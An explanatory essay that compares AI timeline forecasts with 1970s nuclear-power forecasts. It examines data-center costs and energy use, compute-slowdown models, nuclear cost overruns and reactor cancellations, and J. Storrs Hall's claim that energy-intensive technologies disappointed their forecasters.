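# Does dependence on energy and hardware make AI forecasts err like nuclear-power forecasts?

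## What is being compared when AI is likened to nuclear power?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as probabilities over a range of years. These forecasts used to be mostly about when somebody would find the right method. They are now also about construction, because the leading AI systems depend on chip factories, power plants and very large investments.

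Nuclear power once depended on much the same things, and its forecasters did badly. One official forecast quoted by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences put US nuclear capacity in 2000 at 1,200 gigawatts (GW), but the actual figure was 98. One GW is a billion watts, about the output of a large reactor. The worry is that heavy, expensive, power-dependent technologies attract over-optimistic forecasts, and that AI timelines are over-optimistic too. Whether they are depends a good deal on what the two sets of forecasts were about.

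### Compute and what it takes

Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI. Researchers measure it in single arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) or as a number of chips of a standard type. Most of the demand for compute now comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model is first trained to pick up patterns from an enormous body of text. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a leading model takes about 10^26 operations. If every person on Earth did one operation per second, this would take about 400 million years.

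Companies train AI models by spreading the work over hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Experiments and abandoned versions use many times as much compute as the final training run. Running the finished model for users, called inference, then takes roughly 100 trillion operations for a single answer.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the physical chain behind AI from chip design through fabrication and testing to the data centers where chips accumulate and developers train and run their systems. Chips work best packed close together, which makes them very hot, so much of a data center is cooling equipment. Ostrovsky reports that by mid-2026 AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

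The investment is now large enough to show up in national accounts. US spending on data centers, computing hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The 0.7% is the average for 2015 to 2022, according to Juniewicz (2026), *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, so about half of current spending comes from the AI boom and the rest is computing that the country was buying anyway. This split is rough because Epoch AI counts any growth in computer purchases above the old trend as AI, and some of that may be ordinary office equipment.

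### Capital first, electricity second

Energy and hardware matter to very different degrees, though people tend to mention them together. Capital intensity is how much a producer must invest in plant and equipment for each unit of output. Energy intensity is how much energy a technology uses for each unit of service. AI's capital intensity is very high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that each gigawatt of server power requires an investment of $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

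In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the cost of equipment spread over its life. One gigawatt of servers needs 1.14 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads, and average use is 71% of capacity. That comes to about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At the model's price of 8.34 cents each, the electricity costs $0.6 billion, or 7% of the total. Servers account for 60%, according to theCUBE Research, which cites the same model.

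The total depends most on how long the chips stay useful. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. That difference is ten times the electricity bill.

Energy seems more likely to delay AI development than to raise its costs substantially. A finished data center can't run without power, whatever its owner would pay per kilowatt-hour, and Ostrovsky describes companies that installed their own gas turbines because they could not get connected to the grid fast enough. Better chips and software are reducing the energy needed for a given level of performance, but total consumption is rising because developers build bigger models and more people use them.

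### Four things a forecast can be about

A forecast about a technology can concern its unit cost, how much of it is built, how widely people adopt it, or when it can first do something. These kinds of forecast are easy to confuse, and nuclear power and AI match rather poorly when each kind is considered separately.

| Subject of the forecast | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | Price of a kilowatt-hour from a new reactor | Price of a given amount of compute, or of a finished task |
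| Amount built | Gigawatts of reactors in service by 2000 | Gigawatts of data centers, or chips installed, by 2030 |
| Adoption | How much electricity customers want, and how much of it from reactors | How many firms use AI, and for how much of their work |
| Date of a capability | Year of the first chain reaction | Year an AI can do a month-long software project |

The first three rows cover the famous failures of nuclear forecasting. Electricity did not become almost free, utilities did not build a thousand reactors, and customers wanted far less energy than planners had assumed. The fourth row is about whether reactors would work, and they had already been shown to work before the big capacity forecasts came out. Atlantic Council's *Is power ever too cheap to meter?* counts more than 100 US stations that have operated for decades.

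Most AI timelines belong in the fourth row. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a large survey in which researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions explicitly set adoption aside: "Think feasibility, not adoption." But the words "more cheaply" make the forecast depend on one of the other rows too, because a machine that could do every job at ten times the human wage would not count. An error about unit cost would therefore become an error about the date.

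Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, make a similar distinction in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, which tracks capability and cost, investment and adoption, and productivity under separate headings. For capability they use the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. They stress that this shows what is technically feasible, not what is worth deploying. A firm also has to pay to fit the system into its own workflows, a cost nobody observes directly, and then pay for the computing on every task. AI could therefore reach a capability on the forecast date while forecasts of its adoption fail as nuclear-power forecasts did.

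The comparison involves more than a confusion between rows, because in AI the rows depend on each other in an unusual way. Engineers could find out whether a reactor worked without building a thousand of them. But in AI, much of the building comes before the capability, since developers reach new abilities partly by training on more compute. A shortfall in the second row can therefore delay the fourth.

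### From late buildings to late abilities

The hypothesis that AI forecasts err like nuclear ones is then a chain of three claims:

1. Dependence on energy, hardware and large investments makes forecasts of cost and schedule too optimistic.
2. Compute therefore grows more slowly than forecasters expected.
3. AI capabilities therefore arrive later than they expected.

Each link in the argument needs different evidence, and if any one fails, so does the argument against the timeline. The estimated and actual costs of past projects are evidence about the first link.

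The second could fail even where the first holds, because builders may pay the extra cost or get more compute per dollar than they had planned. Even on a fixed budget, a single overrun causes only a short delay. If everything costs 30% more than planned, the same money buys about 23% less compute. But the power capacity of AI data centers has been doubling roughly every year, by Ostrovsky's account, and if compute grew only at that pace, it would make up the shortfall in under five months. A delay of years would require a lasting slowdown in the growth of compute.

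*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models that lasting kind of slowdown and is the most explicit statement of the third link. In its model, an AI's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, so compute affects the time horizon in two ways. The paper combines this model with the observation that time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. It follows that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve the time horizon's.

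Whitfill and colleagues' model depends on an assumption they state openly, that experiments rather than researchers limit progress in algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI methods so quickly that progress speeds up without more hardware. Anyone who expects such a singularity should expect late data centers to matter much less. Whitfill and colleagues tested one of the model's predictions on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a method but differ in training compute. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, with some leveling off at the top, but they do not treat the result as decisive.

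The word "expected" also matters in the second and third links. If a forecaster has already allowed for slower growth in compute, adding a further delay would count the same problem twice.

### Forecasts, targets, scenarios and slogans

Scoring any of this requires knowing which statements were forecasts. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of a standard textbook, defines a forecast as an attempt to predict the future as accurately as the available information allows. A goal, or target, is what somebody would like to happen. When a government falls short of the number of reactors it announced, or a company falls short of its announced gigawatts, that may show only that the target was ambitious. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences warns that such public announcements often obscure both intent and reality, though a forecaster can still take them at face value. It also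 notes that a forecast can have a hidden purpose, as when people use projections of fast-growing demand to push for new power plants.

Scenarios, by contrast, work out what would follow from a set of assumptions. In an interview on the course page Penn State's *World Energy Outlook*, a lead author on the International Energy Agency's main annual report says of its scenarios that "none of which is a forecast". The agency's *Energy demand from AI* includes a "Base Case" in which data-center electricity use grows by around 15% a year from 2024 to 2030. That growth rate looks exactly like a forecast, and many readers will use it as one.

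Some predictions are slogans, including the best-known nuclear one, that electricity would become "too cheap to meter". It comes from a 1954 speech by Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase published by the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concludes that Strauss was speaking for himself. He told the same audience that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions". The electricity industry was annoyed. One utility president called the idea a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill, and customers would still have to pay for the plant and the wires even if fuel were free.

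The same objection applies to Sam Altman's later use of the phrase. Altman, head of OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers, wrote in June 2025 that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp", and that automated data-center production should eventually bring the cost of intelligence close to the cost of electricity. Electricity is 7% of a data center's yearly cost, so nearly all of the other 93% would have to disappear. Altman gives no date or price in *The Gentle Singularity*, and he sells the product. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports that by March 2026 he was conceding at an infrastructure conference that the old energy phrase "didn't quite work". Either man's line could introduce the comparison, but neither belongs in a table of forecasts and outcomes.

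### Bias and bad luck

Suppose we have separated the real forecasts from the rest, and many were badly wrong. Their errors could be random or systematic. Random errors fall on both sides of the truth and cancel out over many cases, however large each one is. A systematic error, or bias, is a tendency to miss in the same direction. Large random errors are a reason to widen an AI timeline by putting more probability on both early and late dates, but only a bias toward early dates is a reason to move the whole timeline later.

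Construction costs show how to tell biased forecasts from unlucky ones. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the estimate at the time of the decision to build with the final cost for 258 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects. If overruns and savings had been equally likely, about 129 of the projects would have gone over, give or take about eight. In fact 86% did, or about 222, which is far too many to put down to luck.

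The average overrun was 28%, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. With a spread that wide, one project 28% over budget would be unremarkable even if estimators had no bias. Across 258 projects, however, the uncertainty around the average is only about two and a half points. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that earlier studies, with few cases, had reached opposite conclusions about whether cost estimates were reliable.

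Many people forecast nuclear capacity, but they did so within a few years of each other and from similar assumptions, so their forecasts are a smaller sample than their number suggests. Ten forecasts that miss the same shock are closer to one observation than to ten. Nearly all the early-1970s models of US energy demand reviewed by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences came out far too high because they missed the oil-price shocks and the efficiency measures that followed.

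Nuclear power is also a single case, picked because its forecasts failed. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on selected examples, with prescient forecasts on one side and embarrassing ones on the other. Evaluating old forecasts in bulk is hard because so many are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear what would have counted.

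One forecast from nuclear history may instead have been too pessimistic. Four years before he oversaw the first nuclear chain reaction, the physicist Enrico Fermi thought one was probably impossible and put the chance at about 10%. He was forecasting a capability, so his estimate is closer to an AI timeline than a forecast of reactor numbers is. But the estimate may not have been wrong, since, as some commenters point out in the online discussion of *Failures in technology forecasting*, things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

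Another commenter there defends small samples because the first data point is very informative to someone who doesn't even know the right order of magnitude. That seems right. The most we can learn from the nuclear case alone is probably that an official forecast looking a few decades ahead can be off by a factor of ten. That is a good reason to distrust a narrow AI timeline, but it doesn't tell us whether the timeline is too short or too long.

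## How wrong were the nuclear-power forecasts, and why?

In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Goodman and Krymm forecast that the world would have 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000, about ten times the actual figure. Actual capacity was about 350 GW, between the 343 GW that Juhn and Kupitz (1996) give for the end of 1995 in *Nuclear power beyond Chernobyl* and the 361 GW that the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International (2005) gives for 2002. To reach 3,600 GW from the 92 GW of 1975, capacity had to grow by about 16% a year for 25 years, but it grew by only about 5.5% a year.

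The same article also gives a figure of 5,300 GW, which Goodman and Krymm used to estimate how much uranium the industry might need if cost were the only consideration and every obstacle peculiar to nuclear power disappeared within ten years. They did not mean it as a forecast. The 3,600 GW forecast also includes some planning targets, because they used national planning objectives for the centrally planned economies where these were available. But those countries made up only 640 GW of the total, so the targets explain little of the error.

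The Atomic Energy Commission is quoted as forecasting in December 1974 that the United States would have 850 to 1,400 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. Even the low end was almost nine times the actual 98 GW. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences credits a forecast of 1,200 GW, which falls inside this range, to the Energy Information Administration. That agency did not exist until 1977, so the commission's own figures are the better ones to score.

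Forecasts for nearer dates were only somewhat more accurate. Goodman and Krymm collected a series of forecasts of US capacity in 1980. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* lists actual capacity as 50.8 GW in 1978. Regulators issued no operating licenses for ten months after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so the 1980 figure was probably not much higher. The ratios below use 51 GW as the actual capacity in 1980.

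| Year of forecast | US capacity expected in 1980 (GW) | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 1964 | 75 | 1.5 |
| 1966 | 95 | 1.9 |
| 1967 | 145 | 2.8 |
| 1970 | 150 | 2.9 |
| 1971 | 151 | 3.0 |
| 1972 | 132 | 2.6 |
| 1974 | 102 | 2.0 |

The oldest forecast of nuclear capacity in 1980 was the closest, though it was too low. Forecasters then raised their numbers for nine years as orders came in, and their forecasts became steadily less accurate. Even in 1974, they expected twice the capacity that existed in 1980. Any reactor due to run in 1980 had to be well under way by 1974, so the 1974 error must have come mostly from late and postponed construction. The errors for 2000 need another explanation, because most of the reactors forecast for that year were still only projections in 1974.

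### The electricity nobody needed

Planners in the early 1970s based their reactor forecasts on forecasts of electricity use. According to Goodman and Krymm, before the oil crisis of 1973–74 these planners firmly believed that electricity use in rich countries would keep growing by 7 to 8% a year for the rest of the century. Electricity use grows sixfold in 25 years at 7.5% a year, but only doubles at 3%.

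US utilities gave up this belief slowly. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) collects forecasts of summer peak demand for nine regions of the country. Until 1972, nearly all of them showed growth of 7% a year or more. The forecast growth rates then fell almost every year, and by 1981 they ranged from 1.8% to 4.2% a year.

Goodman and Krymm saw the oil shock as partly good for nuclear power. They expected nuclear fuel to cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for oil, so a reactor would earn back its extra construction cost in three or four years. On cost alone, they reasoned, nearly every large new power station from 1980 on should be nuclear. They also listed possible obstacles, including finance, licensing, safety and public acceptance, and warned that nobody knew how higher prices would affect demand. Demand proved to be the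 important factor, because expensive fuel raised the price of electricity and slowed the economy, and utilities found they needed far fewer new power stations of any kind.

French forecasts of electricity use show how a small error in a growth rate compounds. *Nuclear Power*, by Global Chance, a group critical of the industry, compares the official forecasts with actual use. Planners assumed that consumption would double every ten years. Their 1964 forecast was 1% too high for 1965, 7% for 1970, 13% for 1975 and 35% for 1985. In 1973, as France was deciding to build a large fleet of reactors, they expected the country to use 750 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000, but it used about 430 billion.

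We can roughly estimate how much of the tenfold error came from overestimating demand. If US electricity use grew by about 3% a year, roughly what utilities had come to expect by 1981, planners who assumed 7.5% would have overestimated the electricity needed in 2000 by a factor of nearly three. The Atomic Energy Commission's range was 9 to 14 times too high, so the remaining factor of three to five would come from overestimating the share of electricity that reactors would supply.

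The IAEA's later revision similarly lowered both the forecast of the world's total generating capacity and nuclear power's share of it. The 1975 forecast of 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity was close to 40% of the expected total, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. Five years later, Krymm and Charpentier's *Nuclear Power Development* forecast a total of 5,230 to 6,200 GW, with nuclear power making up 20 to 27%. This cut the total by roughly a third and the nuclear share by a third to a half. The new nuclear forecast, 1,030 to 1,650 GW, was still three to five times too high.

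### Reactors that nobody ordered

At least 80% of the shortfall consisted of reactors that nobody ordered. US utilities ordered only 251 reactors up to the end of 1982, with a combined capacity of 246 GW, and they ordered none in the rest of the century. If they had finished every one on time, the country would still have had less than a third of the commission's lowest forecast for 2000. Late and expensive construction can't have directly caused the part of the shortfall due to missing orders, although it may well have discouraged utilities from ordering reactors.

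By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 of the reactors they did order, or 45% of the ordered capacity. To find out why, the Energy Information Administration reviewed regulators' decisions and asked the companies. These sources cited lower demand forecasts for 52 reactors, trouble raising money for 44, changing or uncertain regulation for 38, and the loss of a cost advantage over other power stations for 18. State authorities blocked six. Most cancellations had more than one reason, and the agency warns that the counts are an imprecise guide to how much each reason mattered. The counts also rest largely on the companies' own accounts, and a company might blame a regulator or the economy rather than its own planning.

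Finance was the only reason given for five reactors, while regulation was never the only reason given for any. The agency argues that regulation could not be a sufficient reason on its own. It made reactors slower and more expensive to build, which made them harder to finance and less attractive than coal.

Slower demand wasn't always enough reason to cancel a reactor either. Many utilities were burning expensive oil and gas, and a finished reactor would have saved them money even if demand stayed flat. But they often lacked the cash to finish it. In the early 1960s private utilities raised about 30% of their capital from outside investors. By 1980 they needed to raise 53% that way, when most of their shares sold for well below book value. Cancelling a reactor relieved their finances immediately, and because demand was growing slowly, it didn't put the electricity supply at risk.

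GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a review by the congressional audit agency, covers power stations in general and gives a similar list of causes, starting with the slowdown in demand since 1974. But utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel units in the same years that they cancelled 100 reactors. Reactors took longer to build, needed more money and had less certain costs, so utilities had more reason to cancel them.

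Krymm and Charpentier disagreed with all of this. Worldwide orders had fallen from 52 reactors in 1974 to 9 in 1978, and they thought the drop "can not be explained in economic terms". They blamed human and political factors, because nuclear electricity was still cheaper than electricity from imported oil and, in most industrial countries, from coal. But this comparison doesn't seem to rule out an economic explanation, at least for the United States, because a company that doesn't need another power station has little use for a cheap one.

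France comes closest to showing what would have happened without the cancellations. Its national utility, EDF, abandoned no orders, according to Global Chance. Planners in the late 1970s projected 158 GW for 2000, but the country ended up with about 64 GW. Even with a determined state and a working construction program, the projection was too high by a factor of 2.5. That error is much smaller than the American one, although the French projection was made a few years later and covered a shorter period.

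### Prices that hid the cost

The other mistake, about nuclear power's share, had a lot to do with cost, which utilities had misleading information about from the start. In the early 1960s reactors could not compete with coal. Then, in December 1963, General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt, without any subsidy. Two slightly earlier reactors had sold for around $180 per kilowatt even after a subsidy, and coal plants cost $110 to $160. This was a "turnkey" contract, in which the manufacturer designs, builds and licenses the whole plant, hands it over ready to run, and pays for any cost overrun.

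In *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, Montgomery and Quirk (1978) count 13 turnkey plants between the end of 1962 and the middle of 1966. General Electric and Westinghouse appear to have lost about $1 billion on them. Utilities reported paying $1.25 billion for plants that, by a later government estimate, cost $2.33 billion to build. Montgomery and Quirk call such loss figures educated guesses at best, but have little doubt that the losses were large.

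The low prices attracted buyers, and the number of reactors utilities announced rose from two in 1964 to 23 in 1966. Most of the 23 were announced after General Electric stopped offering fixed prices that June. The new buyers had to pay for overruns themselves, and they based their estimates on the earlier turnkey prices. Reactors ordered in 1966 eventually cost about twice the first estimate, and those ordered in 1968 about three times. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, which accounts for a good deal of the increase.

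Montgomery and Quirk doubt that the manufacturers deliberately sold at a loss to create a market. Westinghouse blamed its losses on tougher licensing, falling productivity, and labor costs that rose by 30% a year from 1967, compared with about 5% a year before. These changes came after the turnkey offers had ended, and Montgomery and Quirk found no sign that the manufacturers had known more about them than their customers did.

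Turnkey prices help to explain why the forecasts for 1980 nearly doubled between 1964 and 1967, but they don't explain the forecasts of 1974. By the beginning of 1973, utilities already estimated that newly ordered reactors would cost $420 per kilowatt, more than three times the Oyster Creek price. The forecasters of 1974 knew that reactors had become expensive, but didn't know how much further costs would rise, and they expected fossil fuels to get more expensive too.

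### How far costs ran over

The best US data on estimates and outcomes come from the Energy Information Administration's 1986 report *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, which covers 75 reactors. It measures overnight cost, which excludes interest and price rises during construction. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) calculated the overruns from the same data in 2008. The table shows costs in 1982 dollars per kilowatt and the number of months from the start of site work to commercial operation.

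| Construction began | Reactors | Estimated cost | Actual cost | Overrun | Estimated months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 109% | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 194% | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 248% | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 218% | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 281% | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 169% | 74 | 112 |

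Excluding inflation and interest, the average overrun was 207%, so a typical reactor cost about three times its estimate. It also took about twice as long as planned. The full record was probably worse, because the sample leaves out every reactor that utilities cancelled or expected to finish after 1986.

Utilities learned from experience, starting each group in the table with a higher estimate than the one before. But actual costs rose faster, and because construction took so long, utilities learned of the increases late. In 1972–73 they expected a new reactor to cost $594 per kilowatt, a little less than the 1966–67 group eventually cost. Many of those earlier reactors were still unfinished, so their final costs weren't known. Even halfway through building the 1970–71 group, utilities expected less than half of the eventual cost, and with 90% of the work done their estimates were still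 about a fifth too low.

In real terms, interest rates contributed less to the rise in reactor costs than people often suppose. Including financing, the cost of a reactor rose from about $700 per kilowatt for construction starting in 1966–67 to $3,100 for 1974–75, in 1982 dollars. About 75% of the increase came from using more labor, materials, equipment and land. The other 25% came from financing charges, longer construction and rising input prices. Inflation was so high that real interest rates were negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. In nominal dollars, interest and inflation made up much more of the increase, and utilities still had to raise that money.

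Construction accounts for roughly 70% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so if construction costs triple, the electricity costs about 140% more. This largely explains why reactors ended up with a smaller share than planners expected. By 1982 the Energy Information Administration had concluded that new reactors would be clearly cheaper than coal plants only in New England and the South Atlantic states.

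### Regulation, or design and management?

Why reactors needed so much more labor and material is still disputed, and the cause affects whether the lesson applies elsewhere. Overruns caused by regulation would reflect the politics of nuclear safety, whereas poor design and management could cause the same trouble in other large, complicated projects.

For the years up to 1970, Montgomery and Quirk mostly blame bottlenecks, because the industry had taken on more orders than its suppliers, workers and licensing staff could handle. One survey of delayed plants from that period listed labor trouble at 28 plants, licensing delays at 25, late pressure vessels at 21 and public opposition at 16. After 1970, they argue, opponents of nuclear power changed the rules for the whole industry. In the Calvert Cliffs case of 1971, a court required the Atomic Energy Commission to weigh all of a plant's environmental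 effects before licensing it. The commission applied this requirement to every plant not yet running, and by October 1972 an industry magazine estimated that 48 had fallen behind schedule. New safety rules also forced changes to plants that were already half-built.

An earlier study by Bupp, which Montgomery and Quirk review, supports the argument that regulation raised costs. It found that reactors with long licensing periods cost more, while the time spent on site made no significant difference. But Montgomery and Quirk also report that uncontested construction permits took an average of 8.7 months for applications made in 1966 and 28.3 months for those made in 1970, which counts against blaming protesters for the delays. There were only three uncontested cases in 1970, but the process seems to have been slowing even without opposition.

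The Energy Information Administration got a different result from Bupp's. In its data, construction time was one of the best predictors of overnight cost, which excludes interest. A reactor that took 1% longer to build cost about 1.2% more. It also found that utilities that managed their own construction paid about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager. Federal safety rules applied to both, so management must have mattered, unless the self-managed projects were easier. Utilities that managed their own projects also built more cheaply as they gained experience, while outside contractors did not.

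Utilities also moved to bigger reactors, expecting them to be cheaper per kilowatt, as bigger coal plants had always been. According to the agency's statistics, making a reactor 25% larger would have cut its unit cost by 12% if nothing else had changed. But the larger reactors took 18% longer to build, and that delay was associated with a 22% increase in cost, which more than cancelled the saving.

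The agency acknowledges that it could not separate the effects of regulation from those of management. It had no direct measure of regulation, so it used the construction date as a proxy for both regulation and industry experience, which each grew over time. Regulatory and management problems can also make each other worse. A badly run project takes longer, which makes it more likely to face a new rule, and the resulting rework delays it further and wears down the workforce.

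France had central decision-making, standard designs and more stable regulation than the United States. Yet Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that costs rose as the program went on, and called this "negative learning by doing". If that is right, American regulators and protesters can't be the whole explanation. Escobar Rangel and Leveque later used official audit figures and found a smaller increase than earlier studies had. They also found that costs fell when builders repeated the same model, but rose when France moved to larger ones.

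The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* summarizes a paper by Lovering, Yip and a third author with cost histories for almost 60% of reactors ever built, including those of Japan, Germany, India and South Korea. The institute favors nuclear power, and the authors argue that the US experience misled people about the technology as a whole. This larger sample is better than two countries, but it can't settle what caused the American increases, because countries differ in wages, industrial structure and bookkeeping as well as in regulation. CBO mentions two Japanese reactors of the 1990s that came close to the manufacturer's cost and schedule, but also a Finnish reactor that was already 18 months late by 2007.

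On this evidence, large overruns were not inevitable. But by 1974 they had been normal in the United States for long enough that a forecaster should have expected them to continue, whatever their cause.

### Later forecasts were too low

Many later forecasts were too low, so over-optimism about nuclear power does not by itself explain the errors. Around 2000, the Energy Information Administration projected about 303 GW of world capacity for 2020, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 323 GW. *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*, published by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, gives the actual figure as 398 GW, or 415 GW by the IEA's count. Both projections were 20 to 25% too low. The industry's projection from 2000 was 395 GW, which was almost exactly right, although the actual figure includes Japanese reactors that had stood idle since the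 Fukushima accident.

The US forecasters had made nearly the opposite mistake from the one made in the 1970s. They assumed that hardly anyone would build new reactors and that owners would close old ones at the end of their planned lives, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Instead, owners extended their licenses and ran the plants more efficiently, and Asian countries kept building. The agency then raised its projection for 2020 every year, to 351 GW in 2001, 382 in 2003 and 411 in 2005. Its earlier projections for 2000, even those made in 1999, had also been too low, which it blamed on pessimism after the Chernobyl accident.

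By contrast, Juhn and Kupitz, writing for the IAEA in 1996, forecast too much capacity. They expected 367 to 375 GW in 2000, but the world still had only 361 GW in 2002. All the new reactors they counted were already under construction, so it seems that building again took a little longer than planned.

These errors are tiny compared with those of the 1970s, partly because there was much less change to predict. World nuclear capacity went from 343 GW in 1995 to 398 GW in 2020, so a forecast of no change would have been fairly accurate. We can learn the direction of the bias from the reversal, but very little about its size.

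Forecasts are now rising again. The World Nuclear Association reports that the IAEA's 2026 forecast puts world capacity in 2050 at between 641 and 1,045 GW, up from 377 GW at the end of 2025. The low figure is 14% higher than in the previous year's forecast. Like the 1975 forecast, this one covers 25 years, but it implies growth of only 2 to 4% a year instead of 16%.

### A bias of the technology or of the time?

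Whether the capacity forecasts were too high or too low seems to have depended mainly on when they were made. Forecasts for the same technology were too low in 1962, far too high in the early 1970s and too low again in the 1990s. Each time, forecasters leaned toward recent trends, raising their numbers during the ordering boom and lowering them after Chernobyl. Goodman and Krymm noticed this at the time and remarked that the nuclear outlook depended on "the optimism of the forecaster" and on the date, but they still published a forecast of 3,600 GW.

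Forecasters of the time also overestimated quantities unrelated to reactors, such as total US energy demand and French electricity use. A planner who expected 7% growth would have ordered too many coal plants if coal had been favored instead.

The high cost and long construction times of reactors made the forecast errors larger. A reactor took eight to eleven years to build, so its owner had to guess demand that far ahead and could not learn from finished projects until many more were under way. It also tied up so much money that a utility in financial trouble looked to it first for savings. Neither high cost nor slow construction is specific to nuclear power, so an AI data center shares these problems to the extent that it is also expensive and slow to build.

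Cost estimates, by contrast, were consistently too low, in both boom years and bad years. Every group of US reactors from 1966 to 1977 exceeded its estimated cost by more than 100% on average. Of the errors in the nuclear record, this one looks most like a lasting bias, and it supports the claim that forecasters underestimate the cost and duration of heavy construction.

Forecasts of nuclear capacity were too high by a factor of ten, while costs ran over by a factor of three and schedules by a factor of two. The capacity error was larger largely because demand for electricity after 1973 fell short of expectations. Anyone who applies the tenfold figure to AI is therefore assuming that demand for computing will fall equally short, as well as that data centers will be late and expensive.

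## Do predictions about energy-hungry technologies fail more often?

The nuclear forecasts alone can't establish a pattern, because their forecasters may simply have had bad luck in the 1970s. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who has worked mostly on nanotechnology, argues that their failure was part of one. He found that futurists and science fiction writers of the 1950s and 1960s did well at predicting computers and communications but badly at predicting machines that need a lot of energy. He claims that how far a technology fell short of expectations is "strongly correlated with its energy intensity", as quoted in *J. Storrs Hall is impatient* (2023), a review of the book's 2021 edition.

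If energy use itself makes predictions fail, AI forecasts now have a problem that they didn't have when AI programs ran on a single computer plugged into a wall socket.

### Hall's list of 28 technologies

Hall's evidence is a list of 28 technologies that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein predicted for roughly the present day. The examples in *Book Review* (2022) include pocket telephones, orbital space stations, nuclear rockets, fusion power, and travel at 1,000 miles an hour for a cent a mile. Hall scored how much of each prediction had come true and compared the scores with the energy each technology needs. Industrial robots got 100%, home robots 90% and AI 80%. The "global library", which we call the internet, got 150% because it went beyond what the writers had imagined. Lunar bases and undersea cities scored far lower.

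Hall argues that the predictions failed because the people making them assumed energy use would keep growing. From the country's founding until the 1970s, energy use per American grew about 2% a year, then levelled off at around 10 kilowatts. Technologies that needed more energy stalled, and Hall thinks money and talent moved into fields like computing, where energy hardly mattered.

If the 2% growth had continued, each American would now use about two and a half times as much energy. That might have made flying much more common, but it's hard to see how it would have produced a lunar base.

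### One judge and two unlucky fields

Hall chose the list, awarded the scores and had a theory about the result, so a second judge would have helped. Some of the scores for low-energy technologies look generous. Hall gave home robots 90% when most of the ones people bought were vacuum cleaners, and also counted self-driving cars as a success. Stricter scores for these would weaken the correlation.

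A bigger problem is that the failures cluster in two fields. According to *Book Review*, Hall thinks the three writers did reasonably well overall, with transportation and space travel as the two big exceptions. The 28 predictions are therefore closer to a single comparison of those two fields with everything else than to 28 separate tests of the energy theory, and anything else unusual about those fields could produce the same pattern.

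Safety rules are an obvious possible explanation for these failures. A machine that carries people quickly uses a lot of energy and can also kill them, so governments regulate it. *Your Book Review*, a reader's essay on Hall's book, describes Molt Taylor's Aerocar, a flying car that waited seven years for an airworthiness certificate. In 1975 Taylor was negotiating with Ford about mass production when, by his account, federal agencies objected that "everybody would have one" and they could not handle the traffic, which had nothing to do with fuel.

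Hall agrees that regulation caused much of the failure, and says there is "no technological or economic reason" for the lack of flying cars. In the book, Hall attributes the regulation to a cultural fear of energy, which would make energy the original cause. That explanation is very hard to test, and worries about crowded skies would apply just as much to aircraft that used no fuel.

*Why I'm so excited about solar and batteries* offers a decent reply on Hall's side. It argues that slow progress in energy technology mattered more than regulation, because the slowdown was global. Other countries built bullet trains but didn't get flying cars either. American rules therefore can't be the whole explanation, although every rich country regulates aircraft heavily.

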